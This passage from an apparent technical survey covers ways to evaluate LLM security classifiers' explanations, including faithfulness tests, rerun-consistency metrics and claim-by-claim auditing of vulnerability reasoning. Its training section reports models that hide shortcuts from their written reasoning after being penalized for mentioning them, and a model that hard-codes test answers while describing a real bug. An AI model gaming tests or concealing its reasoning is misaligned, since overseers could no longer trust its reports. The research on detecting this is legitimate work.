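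A comparison of CC-SHAP with existing tests covered 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 samples per task. The tests gave very different results. For Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, the share of explanations that passed on one task ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. CC-SHAP's results were more stable across repeated runs than those of the other tests, because a model tends to draw on the same input tokens even when it words its explanation differently.

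### A test on phishing emails

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal, 2025) applied an adapted version of CC-SHAP to phishing detection. Three small open models classified 20 phishing emails and 20 legitimate ones and explained their verdicts. The researchers sampled random combinations of tokens to leave visible and replaced the rest with a filler token.

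| Model | CC-SHAP, phishing | CC-SHAP, legitimate | Accuracy, phishing | Accuracy, legitimate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.966 | 0.978 | 40% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.955 | 0.974 | 30% | 100% | 0.46 |
| WizardLM 2 7B | 0.123 | 0.192 | 80% | 95% | 0.86 |

Accuracy on the phishing emails is the same as recall. The study does not report F1, but it can be calculated from the other figures. For example, Llama 2 7B caught 8 of the 20 phishing emails and raised no false alarms, so its F1 is 16/28, or about 0.57. Over all 40 emails, accuracy was 70% for Llama 2 7B, 65% for Llama 3 8B and 87.5% for WizardLM 2 7B.

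One of the phishing emails posed as a customer survey from Chase Bank. Llama 2 7B called it legitimate and explained that the link led to a secure website. That reply had a CC-SHAP score of 0.991. WizardLM 2 7B correctly called the email phishing and pointed out that the sender's address did not belong to Chase, but its reply scored 0.285.

The study shows that a high CC-SHAP score does not guarantee accuracy. Llama 2 7B's CC-SHAP scores were almost the same for legitimate and phishing emails, although it correctly classified all the legitimate emails and fewer than half of the phishing ones.

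Kuikel and colleagues also describe a trade-off between accuracy and consistency, but they have too little data to support the claim. They tested three models, two of them from the same family. They used only 20 phishing emails, so Llama 2 7B's true recall could plausibly be from 22% to 61%, and WizardLM 2 7B's from 58% to 92%. They also don't compare each model's scores for its right and wrong verdicts, which would test the trade-off more directly.

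The accuracy ranking was not stable either. When the researchers trained the models on thousands of emails, Llama 3 8B reached 93.3% accuracy on validation data, Llama 2 7B 90.9% and WizardLM 2 7B 83.7%. The CC-SHAP scores come from the models before this training. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current classifiers.

The Llama scores are also surprisingly high, since the same Llama 2 7B scored between −0.16 and 0.09 in Parcalabescu and Frank's main results. The emails or the adapted procedure may account for the difference. The scores could also be high because no token stood out. If three tokens had shares of (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) for the verdict and (0.32, 0.33, 0.35) for the explanation, CC-SHAP would be 0.997, even though their ranking is reversed. Llama 2 7B labelled 32 of the 40 emails legitimate, so its verdicts may not have depended much on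 any particular word.

Attributions can also differ between similarly accurate classifiers. In *Automated Trust-Aware Software Vulnerability Scoring via Explainable Feature Alignment*, Mirtaheri, Majd and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, a small language model, to rate the severity of vulnerabilities from their CVE descriptions. They trained one version on full descriptions and another on descriptions without the most influential words. The first predicted how an attacker reaches the flaw with 90.4% accuracy, and the second with 89.0%. But for attacks over a network, a score for how well the influential words matched the official definition fell from 70 to 25. Some of that fall was inevitable because removed words can't influence the model. The score also rewards relying on words that experts consider relevant, so it doesn't measure faithfulness.

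### Practical limits for code

CC-SHAP takes a lot of compute on long inputs. An input with *p* tokens has 2^*p* combinations of visible and hidden tokens, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample only 2*p* + 1 of them. Even then, one example took about four minutes, and many of their inputs were only a sentence or two. By the same rule, a function of 2,000 tokens would need 4,001 partly hidden versions for the verdict and at least as many again for the explanation, and each version would take longer to process than a short sentence.

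*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) replaces Shapley values with LIME, a faster but less precise way to estimate contributions. This made it possible to score tens of thousands of explanations instead of about a hundred.

An evaluator could also test fewer combinations by hiding whole lines instead of individual tokens. `greet` has eight lines, which gives 256 combinations, few enough to test them all. But hiding lines, like editing them, can create a new flaw. For example, if lines 3 and 4 are hidden, nothing limits the copy on line 5.

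CC-SHAP is also hard to apply to closed models. It needs the probability of each output token, which many commercial services don't provide, so Parcalabescu and Frank tested only open models. An evaluator could estimate the probability of a verdict by sending each version many times. For `greet`, 20 runs of 256 versions would take 5,120 requests. Repetition won't work for the explanation, because its exact wording may never occur twice.

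### Inserting a mistake into the reasoning

An evaluator could start a classifier's reasoning about `greet` with the false claim that line 3 rejects every length of 32 or more, then let the classifier continue. If the verdict depends on the reasoning, it should change to "not vulnerable" unless the classifier corrects the error.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, ran this kind of test on 12 open reasoning models. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems from seven areas, including code generation, mathematics and law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed passage of reasoning that leads to a particular wrong answer. The test then works as follows:

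1. The model solves the problem normally.
2. It solves the problem again with the flawed passage at the start of its reasoning.
3. An LLM judge identifies which answer each part of the two replies supports.

The model passes if it meets three conditions. First, the reasoning and the final answer must agree in the normal reply. Second, they must also agree in the altered reply, unless that reply includes an explanation for the change in position. Third, the inserted passage must change either the answer or the conclusion of the reasoning. Han and colleagues count only cases in which the passage contradicts the model's original position.

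The models failed in 49.7% of these cases. Pass rates ranged from 26% for Magistral Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. Most failures came from contradictions in the altered reply. For example, a model might accept the flawed passage, then give the right answer without identifying the error.

Code generation had the lowest pass rate of the seven areas, at 24%, compared with 70% for legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to fix any mistake to finish a program or a calculation, and often does so silently. The models wrote programs and the evaluators ran tests on them, so the 24% figure may not apply to vulnerability detection.

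The pass rate is also a questionable measure of faithfulness, because a model can fail by doing what a developer would want a security classifier to do. Under the published definition, a model fails if it openly identifies the inserted mistake and returns to its original answer, since neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed.

RFEval covers 12 models and seven tasks, so it gives stronger evidence than the phishing study about whether accuracy is related to faithfulness. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09, with a plausible range of −0.14 to 0.31. That range rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one.

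Closed models are difficult to test this way too, because many of the services that offer them block changes to the reasoning. When Han and colleagues put the flawed passage into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had written.

### Comparing the tests with expert labels

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether such tests can identify individual unfaithful replies. They collected more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning from four models on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled each piece faithful or unfaithful and discussed the cases they disagreed on.

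| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

Wrong answers were more than twice as likely as right ones to come with unfaithful reasoning (52% versus 23%). Correctness and faithfulness can still diverge, as Shen and colleagues emphasize.

They then compared 11 methods for detecting the unfaithful pieces. F1 here measures how well a method finds unfaithful reasoning. These are averages over the 16 combinations of model and subject:

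| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Guess at random | 0.32 |
| Remove steps from the reasoning | 0.36 |
| Make the model answer early | 0.41 |
| Add a mistake to the reasoning | 0.45 |
| Ask an LLM judge about the whole reasoning | 0.62 |

The tests that edit the reasoning did only slightly better than guessing. Methods that need output probabilities were often worse, and the researchers could run them only on the two open models.

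Agreement with the experts does not show that an LLM judge is the best measure of faithfulness. The experts could not observe how a model reached its answer, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps and one-sided use of evidence. An LLM judge is given the same text and can check for the same signs. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people can judge only plausibility applies to both. An editing test's results might differ from the experts' judgments because the test is wrong, or because it detects a dependence that nobody can see by reading.

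### Why redundant reasoning defeats these tests

An edit to the reasoning is informative only if the model needs the edited part. Suppose a classifier writes this about `greet`:

```
1. Line 3 allows len to equal 32.
2. The last valid position in name is 31.
3. Line 6 writes to position len.
4. When len is 32, line 6 therefore writes past the end.
```

If an evaluator deletes step 1, the verdict will probably stay the same, because step 4 repeats the important information. The evaluator might conclude that the classifier ignores its reasoning, even though the verdict could depend entirely on step 4. Changing step 1 to a false statement has a similar problem, because the model can still read the rest of the reasoning and line 3 of the code in the prompt.

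Shen and colleagues' results fit this account. Adding a mistake worked best in mathematics, where each step usually depends on the one before, with an F1 of 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B. On biology questions, its F1 was only 0.15 for GPT-4o mini. Shen and colleagues explain that in subjects that depend on knowledge, edits often change steps that don't affect the answer.

The effect of editing the reasoning also depends on the model's ability. *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 models of very different sizes on mathematics problems with corrupted reasoning. Arithmetic mistakes reduced small models' accuracy by 50–60% but affected larger models much less. Unnecessary extra steps reduced accuracy by no more than 6%, even in the smallest models. A strong model may keep its verdict after an edit because it ignores its reasoning or because it corrects the mistake,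 and the verdict alone doesn't show which.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by changing every statement that carries the same information. In the example, that means altering steps 1 and 4 together. If the verdict still doesn't change, the evaluator can read the new reasoning to see whether the model rejected the false claim. The evaluator should also check whether the classifier gives the same verdict from the code alone. If it does, an unchanged verdict after an edit is only weak evidence about whether the reasoning is faithful.

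Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, avoid relying on a single test by separating three properties:

- *Sufficiency*: the reasoning contains enough information to determine the answer.
- *Completeness*: once the reasoning is known, the original prompt adds nothing more about the answer.
- *Necessity*: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

The redundant reasoning about `greet` can be sufficient even if no single step is necessary. If the verdict depended on `memcpy` but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is incomplete.

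These properties are also difficult to measure. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions with a misleading hint, using only cases where the hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%. But a measure of necessity, based on how much the answer's probabilities changed when the reasoning was removed, ranked the DeepSeek model higher. Measures based on how sensitive the answer was to small changes in each token ranked Qwen higher, as expected from the acknowledgement rates. The test covered only two models, and the sensitivity measures require access to a model's internal numbers.

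### How training changes what the reasoning reveals

Training can make written reasoning less faithful without making the answers worse. Han and colleagues compared the same models at different stages of training. MiMo-7B passed 60% of their faithfulness tests after learning from worked examples, but 46% after further training that rewarded correct answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the pass rate fell from 61% to 51%. Han and colleagues suggest that such rewards depend on the answer and its format, but not on whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

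Penalizing what a model writes can also hide the behaviour an evaluator wants to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

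A company could cause the same problem by penalizing a security classifier whenever its reasoning mentions an irrelevant cue, such as a comment or a function name. The classifier might learn to stop mentioning the cue while still relying on it.

Jia and colleagues change how the model learns from the reward but leave the reward itself the same. In one task, a model earns a reward when its repaired code passes visible tests. It can cheat by hard-coding the expected answers while its reasoning describes a real bug. They limited how much the model could learn from direct links between the prompt and the answer, so that more of the learning had to go through the reasoning. This made the cheating more visible in what the model wrote.

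## Measuring whether repeated runs give the same findings and reasons

An evaluator measures rerun consistency by sending the same input several times and comparing the replies, whereas faithfulness tests change the code or the reasoning and compare the results. The evaluator doesn't need to know the right answer, so the method also works on new code. Developers can use the measurement to see how much a report depends on which run produced it.

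### Agreement on the verdict, the location and the cause

Suppose a classifier examines `greet` three times. The flaw is still that a length of 32 passes the check on line 3, so line 6 writes one byte past the end of `name`.

| Run | Verdict | Line cited | Cause named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vulnerable | 6 | A: `len` can equal 32, so the write lands past the end of `name` |
| 2 | Vulnerable | 3 | A: the check is off by one, so the final zero overflows the buffer |
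| 3 | Vulnerable | 6 | B: a negative `len` makes the write land before the start of `name` |

Cause B is wrong because `len` has an unsigned type and can't be negative.

Three runs make three pairs. All three pairs agree on the verdict, so pairwise verdict agreement is 100%. Only runs 1 and 2 agree on the cause, so cause agreement is one third. Location agreement is also one third, because only runs 1 and 3 cite the same line, and they cite it for different reasons.

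A program can compare line numbers, so location is the easiest thing to check after the verdict. But a flaw can involve several lines, and one faulty helper function can cause a separate report at every place that calls it. *Mjolnir* (2026), a system of LLM agents that searches security firmware for flaws, merges reports like these when they describe the same underlying mechanism.

### How to calculate agreement

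*Pairwise agreement* is the share of pairs of runs that match. If *m* runs examine a function and *n* of them name a particular cause, then:

pairwise agreement = Σ n(n − 1) / (m(m − 1)), summed over the causes

For A, A and B this gives (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2) = 1/3.

*All-runs agreement* is the share of items on which every run gives the same answer. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of LLM fact-checking, uses it with three runs per claim. All-runs agreement falls as the number of runs grows, so figures from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable. If a classifier reports a flaw 90% of the time, independently on each run, the chance that every run reports it is 73% for three runs, 59% for five and 35% for ten.

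*Jaccard overlap* suits a scan that returns a list of findings. It is the number of findings that two runs share, divided by the number that appear in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two runs with ten findings each, eight of them shared, have an overlap of 8 / 12, or 0.67.

*Chance-corrected agreement*, such as the kappa that researchers report for human graders, can be low even when raw agreement is high. Suppose a classifier examines 100 functions twice. It labels 96 safe both times and 1 vulnerable both times, and its labels differ for the other 3, so raw agreement is 97%. Each run flags 2.5% of the functions on average. Two runs that flagged functions at random at that rate would agree 0.025² + 0.975² = 95.1% of the time, so kappa is only 0.38.

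In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) prefers Gwet's AC1, a correction that assumes far less chance agreement than kappa does when one answer dominates. For the same 100 functions, AC1 is 0.97. In one of Shergadwala's tests, LLM judges agreed with themselves 99.80% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.996 and a kappa of 0.523, which Shergadwala treats as a statistical artifact.

For a security classifier, I would not dismiss it so quickly — the low figure reflects a real problem.

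The two runs flagged four functions in total, but only one function appeared in both sets. The flagged functions are the ones a developer reads, so an evaluator should report the overlap between the flagged sets as well as raw agreement.

### Why similar wording is a poor measure

Comparing wording is as poor a way to check whether two runs agree as it is to check an explanation against a reference. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that methods based on wording give a perfect score only when the replies are identical. Code has the same problem. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of a program per experiment. All of them were correct, and they differed in names, comments and layout.

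Explanations with similar wording can also name different causes. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) relies on single runs of its auditing system, partly because three audits of one project produced similar text. For the most serious findings, similarity exceeded 0.95 on a measure that converts sentences to lists of numbers and compares them. Changing one identifier can reverse a diagnosis, so these scores are weak evidence that the audits named the same causes.

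The survey describes a better approach, which is to group replies by meaning and then measure how spread out the groups are. If *p* is the share of replies in each group, the spread is the entropy:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Entropy is 0 when every run names the same cause. For three runs, it is 0.64 if they name causes A, A and B, and 1.10 if they name three different causes. A person or an LLM judge still has to decide which causes are the same, and any mistakes they make affect the score.

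### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called *temperature* controls how random that choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, so identical inputs should in theory give identical replies.

In practice, repeated runs often give different results. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors do many calculations at once, and the order can vary between runs. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. *Agent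 Skills in the Wild* (2026) also mentions changes in how a provider runs the model as a source of variation.

That study used an LLM to classify the security of add-ons for AI agents. At temperature zero, the label changed between runs for 11 of 200 add-ons (5.5%). Rewording the prompt changed the label for 18.

The code locations a model reports can vary more between runs than its labels. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) asked four models to list the faulty lines in buggy Java programs, 13 times each at temperature zero. On programs from real projects, between 71% and 87% of cases produced more than one set of lines. This share doesn't indicate how widely the answers are scattered. Gemini 2.5 Flash varied in 82% of cases, with an average of 1.8 different sets per case, while DeepSeek-V3 varied in 79%, with an average of 5.5.

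Users can't always choose a temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out that GPT-5 doesn't allow it. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) notes that a team can get repeatable output by hosting an open model itself and controlling the other sources of variation. Even then, the output is only one of the replies the model could plausibly have given, and getting it repeatedly doesn't show how close the decision was.

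Ullah and colleagues tested how temperature affects security verdicts in 2023. They ran five models ten times on each of four programs, with six prompts. At the recommended temperature of 0.2, every model changed its verdict on at least one test. At a temperature of 0, three models were fully consistent, but GPT-4 and a version of PaLM 2 were not. With four of the six prompts, GPT-4 flagged the program with the ampersand overflow in 8, 4, 4 and 2 of ten runs.

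The three consistent models were no more useful. With every prompt, each gave the same verdict on the ampersand program and its patched version, so each was right exactly half the time.

The reasons also changed between runs. In one run, the other version of PaLM 2 gave a missing length check as the flaw. In a later run, at a temperature of 0.2, it classified the same program as safe on the grounds that a variable keeps track of the position in the buffer, which was also wrong.

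### Which findings recur

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) used five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models to scan ten small JavaScript projects. Each configuration scanned each project five times, for a total of 250 model runs. They work for Snyk, and their reference set is the output of Snyk Code, a static analyser that Snyk sells. A "matched" finding therefore agrees with Snyk Code, and an "unmatched" one may still be a real flaw.

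| Findings | Distinct findings | In all five runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 158 | 134 | 85% |
| Unmatched | 161 | 22 | 14% |

Another 80 of the unmatched findings appeared in only one run. The totals count each configuration separately, so they can include the same flaw up to five times.

Part of the gap comes from the way Tal and colleagues count. A finding matches if it names the same type of vulnerability as a reference finding, even if it cites a different line. An unmatched finding counts as recurring only if the type, file and line are all the same in another run. If a model reported one unmatched flaw at line 40 in one run and line 42 in the next, the flaw would count as two findings.

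Two of the unmatched findings show that recurrence does not establish whether a finding is real. All 25 model runs on one project reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker alter a database query. The function only prints the query and returns an empty list, so there was nothing to attack. On another project, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk Code had missed, and Tal and colleagues think it is probably real. If the runs cited the same lines each time, these two account for 10 of the 22 unmatched findings that recurred in every run.

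A configuration can also miss the same flaws every time. On the largest project, Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort was perfectly stable, with an F1 of 40% against the reference set in every run. It missed every path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes ten scans of an old version of Pillow, a Python image library. The system first lists pieces of code that resemble past vulnerabilities, and GPT-5 mini then judges each one. GPT-5 mini received the same 8,115 pieces of code in all ten scans.

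The ten scans reported similar numbers of locations, between 125 and 147 each, but often different ones. Together they reported 243 different locations, of which only 56 appeared in every scan and 55 appeared in just one. A second scan added 32 new locations on average, which implies that two scans have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.62.

Agreement looks much better across all the candidates, 93.1% of which got the same verdict in all ten scans. Most of those were code that the model dismissed every time. As with the 100 functions above, including safe code in the agreement rate hides how much the scans disagreed about what to report.

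The errors were not independent either. The system judges candidates in small batches, and the 509 that switched between "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable" came from 153 of the 1,345 batches. When the model changed its verdict on one candidate in a batch, it tended to change its verdict on others too. Several matching verdicts from the same batch are therefore weaker evidence than the same number from separate requests.

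Wu and colleagues also ran stronger models on the same candidates. One GPT-5 mini scan covered 78% of the locations that GPT-5.5 reported, almost the same as the 79% overlap between two GPT-5 mini scans. Without the repeated scans, an evaluator might have attributed the other 22% to a difference between the models.

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could find a known flaw in each of four WordPress plugins, using five prompts and running each combination three times. A flaw counted as found only if the model reported the right type, entry point and parameter, which is stricter than comparing verdicts. A model's consistency here is the share of its 20 plugin and prompt combinations in which all three runs found the flaw or all three missed it.

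| Model | Consistency | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 63% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75% | 48% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 50% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 50% | 35% |

Claude found the most flaws but was less consistent than Gemini, which often missed the same flaws on repeated runs. No model found the flaw in one plugin, so five of each model's 20 combinations counted as consistent because every run failed. Without that plugin, consistency would be 93% for Gemini, 67% for Claude and 33% for the two Qwen models.

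Qwen 3.5 found 35% of the flaws in each of the three runs, but its result changed in half of the combinations. Comparing only the detection rates would have made it look perfectly stable.

### Comparing reasons across runs

The Snyk, Pillow and web-plugin studies compare the types and locations of findings, and whether a model found a known flaw. None measures whether repeated runs give the same root cause, and the closest evidence comes from outside the security field.

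Shergadwala had four LLMs judge whether computer-generated personnel documents followed instructions, such as a limit of 200 words. Each judge wrote a justification and then answered yes or no. The judges examined each document up to 90 times at temperature zero. A program extracted the main evidence from each justification, such as a number or a quotation, and grouped similar evidence together. *Reasoning stability* is the share of runs in the largest group. For example, if two of three runs gave evidence A and the third gave evidence B, reasoning stability would be two thirds.

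Verdict agreement averaged above 99%. Reasoning stability was above 90% when the judge had to find particular items in the text, such as project examples, but only 19% when it had to check the 200-word limit. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and answer "yes" both times. At least one of those counts must be wrong, but comparing the verdicts would not reveal the error.

The results for matters of style, which ranged from 35% to 83%, are harder to interpret. Shergadwala used a very strict similarity threshold because otherwise the program could not distinguish "155" from "156". A threshold that strict can also count two justifications as different when they mean the same thing. The score also depends on the number of runs. For the 200-word limit, it was 33% with five runs and 19% with all 90.

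A security evaluator could avoid the similarity threshold by asking a judge whether two explanations name the same cause. Ten runs make 45 pairs for each function, so sorting the explanations into groups first takes less work. If a reference explanation exists, the evaluator can also grade each run against it. Both comparisons are useful because two runs that fail to match the reference may have made the same mistake or different ones.

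### What reruns do to precision and recall

Rerun consistency affects which recall figure an evaluator should report. In the `greet` example, ordinary recall is 100% however the evaluator combines the runs. If the explanation also has to be right, recall averages 67% over single runs, but it is 100% if one correct run is enough and 0% if every run has to be correct.

Precision can change between repeated runs while recall stays almost the same. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5.5 audited the same blockchain programs three times and found 79, 79 and 78 of 120 known flaws. Its total reports fell from 274 to 242 to 226, so precision rose from 28.8% to 34.5% without any change to the system. If a team had edited its prompt between the first and third runs, it might have credited the edit for the improvement.

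If correct findings recur more often than mistaken ones, keeping only recurring findings should raise precision. The Snyk figures can illustrate this. Each cell shows the number of matched findings out of all findings.

| Configuration | All findings | In all five runs | Matches lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium effort | 25 of 30 (83%) | 25 of 28 (89%) | 0 |
| Opus 4.6, high effort | 26 of 32 (81%) | 25 of 28 (89%) | 1 |
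| Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 35 of 71 (49%) | 26 of 32 (81%) | 9 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | 36 of 96 (38%) | 29 of 34 (85%) | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 36 of 90 (40%) | 29 of 34 (85%) | 7 |
| Total | 158 of 319 (50%) | 134 of 156 (86%) | 24 |

The filter raises the matched share from 50% to 86% but loses 24 matches, or 15% of them. Most of the benefit goes to the configurations that reported the most unmatched findings. These percentages don't measure precision, because the two groups are counted by different rules and an unmatched finding isn't necessarily false. The filter would also keep some false findings, such as the SQL injection that doesn't exist.

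Experts may not agree on which findings are false either. When more than one maintainer labelled the same 56 findings for *Mjolnir*, they agreed 51% of the time, no better than chance. One maintainer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw on its own.

A filter that kept only findings repeated in all ten Pillow scans would have discarded most of the known vulnerabilities they found. The old version contained 21 vulnerabilities that the developers later disclosed and fixed, and five of them were among the 8,115 candidates. The ten scans found four of those five at least once, but a typical scan found only one. At most one of the four can therefore have appeared in every scan, so the filter would have discarded at least three.

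Combining the findings from every scan would have kept all four flaws, but a developer would have had 243 locations to check instead of about 134. Later scans also added fewer new locations, since three scans already covered 76% of the 243 and five covered 86%. More scans could not have found the other 16 vulnerabilities, because an earlier stage never passed them to the model.

A less drastic option is to rank findings by how often the same cause recurs, rather than the same verdict, and let developers start at the top. For `greet`, cause A would have a count of two and cause B a count of one, so the developer would read the right explanation first.

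### Testing consistency with follow-up questions

An evaluator can also ask a model about something that its explanation implies. Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Examiner*, automate this for multiple-choice questions:

1. A program or an LLM breaks the question and the explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object.
2. The system looks for statements that connect, such as two in which the object of one is the subject of the other.
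3. An LLM turns them into a yes-or-no question, and the system works out which answer would fit the explanation.
4. The system asks the original model and checks whether its answer is the expected one.

For `greet`, an explanation might state that line 3 allows a length of 32 and that this length causes a write past the end of `name`. The model should then answer "yes" to follow-up questions such as "Does the check on line 3 allow a write past the end of `name`?" and "Is the function safe when `len` is 31?" These questions test whether the model applies its diagnosis, whereas a rerun might only repeat a memorised one.

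Villa and colleagues had people rate the follow-up questions. The top rating meant that a question could reveal a contradiction and came with the right expected answer. The best version of the full method produced a top-rated question in 45% of attempts, compared with 38.3% for the best version that used only an LLM. The full method produced no question in 30% of attempts, against 6.7% for the LLM alone, but a program can easily detect and discard those failures. Of the remaining questions, 64% got the top rating with the full method and 41% with the LLM alone.

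These ratings measure how good the questions are, not how many inconsistencies they exposed. They cover only 20 explanations, all from one older model answering questions about social bias, so the method is untested on code. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect an explanation that contradicts its own verdict.

They also acknowledge that an unexpected answer could be due to chance. An evaluator can check by asking each follow-up question several times. If the model answers "yes" in five of ten runs, its answers are inconsistent, so a single "no" is weak evidence that it contradicts the explanation. If it answers "no" in all ten, the answers conflict with the explanation.

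## Checking the explanation against the code and against itself

An evaluator can also audit an explanation without asking the model follow-up questions. The evaluator splits the explanation into claims, looks for each claim in the code, and checks whether the claims support the verdict. This needs no reference explanation, unlike the reasoning F1 of Lu and colleagues.

### Splitting an explanation into claims

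Suppose a classifier labels `greet` vulnerable and writes this:

```
The buffer name holds 32 bytes. The check on line 3 lets len
equal 32, so line 6 writes one byte past the end. The input
comes from a network socket, so an attacker controls len.
```

| Claim | What the code shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `name` holds 32 bytes | Line 2 declares 32 | Supported |
| Line 3 lets `len` equal 32 | Line 3 rejects only larger values | Supported |
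| Line 6 writes one byte past the end | The last valid position is 31 | Supported |
| The input comes from a network socket | No caller is visible | Cannot tell |
| An attacker controls `len` | No caller is visible | Cannot tell |

One simple measure of code grounding is the share of claims that the code supports, which here is 3/5, or 60%. The two unsupported claims affect how serious the flaw is, but the verdict doesn't depend on them. If only the claim about line 3 had been unsupported, the explanation would be worthless despite a higher score of 80%.

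Adding trivial but true claims, such as "line 7 prints a greeting", could also raise a model's score. Three such claims would raise it from 60% to 75%. An evaluator should therefore count contradicted and unverifiable claims separately, and mark the claims that the verdict depends on.

Explanations written in ordinary prose are difficult to check. Hu and colleagues had two security experts read free-form explanations from four models, covering 64 pairs of vulnerable and patched code. Depending on the model, between 19% and 34% of the replies relied on claims that nobody could verify from the code provided. For example, Sonnet 5 judged one Linux function safe because of an "accepted kernel convention" about how other code calls it.

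Hu and colleagues say in their summary of the audit that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but their table contains no such figure. The closest is 61%, the share of Sonnet 5's appeals to outside knowledge that the experts judged wrong. The other three models almost never made such appeals.

One of their examples is also doubtful. Sonnet 5 cited CVE-2019-6974 when it flagged a function called `kvm_ioctl_create_device`, and the researchers object that this CVE is a reference-counting defect, not a use-after-free. According to the CVE's public description, a reference-counting mistake in that same function leads to a use-after-free. The citation was wrong only for the patched version, which the model also flagged.

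### A structured record of the reasoning

To avoid parsing prose, Hu and colleagues have the model fill in a form, which their framework VERA (Vulnerability Explanation Reasoning Auditor) then checks. They illustrate it with the use-after-free that an out-of-date comment disguises. In simplified form, the code is:

```c
1   void evict_entry(cache_t *c, int id) {
2       entry_t *e = cache_lookup(c, id);
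3       if (e == NULL)
4           return;
5       cache_remove(c, id);     /* removes entry e */
6       e->refs--;
7       if (e->refs == 0) {
8           free(e->name);
9           free(e);
10      }
11      audit_log("evicted %s", e->name);
12  }
```

When the reference count reaches zero, lines 8 and 9 release the entry and its name, and line 11 then reads the name. The function `cache_remove` only deletes an index key. The model believed the comment, concluded that line 5 releases `e`, and reported line 6 as the use-after-free. Its record has four parts:

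```
1. Scope        pointer e, allocated at the start
                allocate: cache_lookup    free: cache_remove
                read: e->refs
2. Trace        line 2   cache_lookup    e is allocated
                line 5   cache_remove    e is freed
                line 6   read e->refs    e is still freed
3. Properties   use-after-free: found
4. Conclusion   vulnerable, because of the use-after-free
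```

The form works because many memory flaws are sequences of states. A block of memory is first unallocated, then allocated, then freed. Any access to freed memory is a use-after-free, and freeing it again is a double free. If the program loses its last pointer to a block that is still allocated, the block leaks.

VERA runs eight checks on the record:

| Check | What it looks for | Who decides |
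|---|---|---|
| Scope | Variables and memory operations that the record invents or leaves out | Program |
| Assumptions | Claims that rest on names, comments or conventions instead of code | LLM |
| Paths | Trace steps on a path that the record never declared | Program |
| Dead code | Steps inside code that cannot run, such as `if (0)` | Program |
| Coverage | Operations listed in the scope but missing from the trace | Program |
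| State changes | Changes that do not fit the operation, or come in the wrong order | Program |
| Aliases | Two pointers to the same memory that the record treats differently | LLM |
| Verdict | Conclusions that do not follow from the trace and the properties | Program, plus an LLM for the written rationale |

For `evict_entry`, the scope check finds that the record omits the releases on lines 8 and 9 and the read on line 11. The assumptions check flags the assumption that `cache_remove` releases `e`, and the state check flags the change to "freed" on line 5. The verdict check should pass because the conclusion follows from the false trace, so checking only for internal consistency would have missed the error.

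### Planting errors to test the auditor

Nobody has a large set of explanations in which experts have marked every reasoning error, so Hu and colleagues plant errors themselves. They make one change to a record, such as deleting a trace step or reversing the verdict, and test whether the matching check detects it. *Recall* is the share of planted errors that the matching check catches. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of records with a different planted error that the check wrongly flags.

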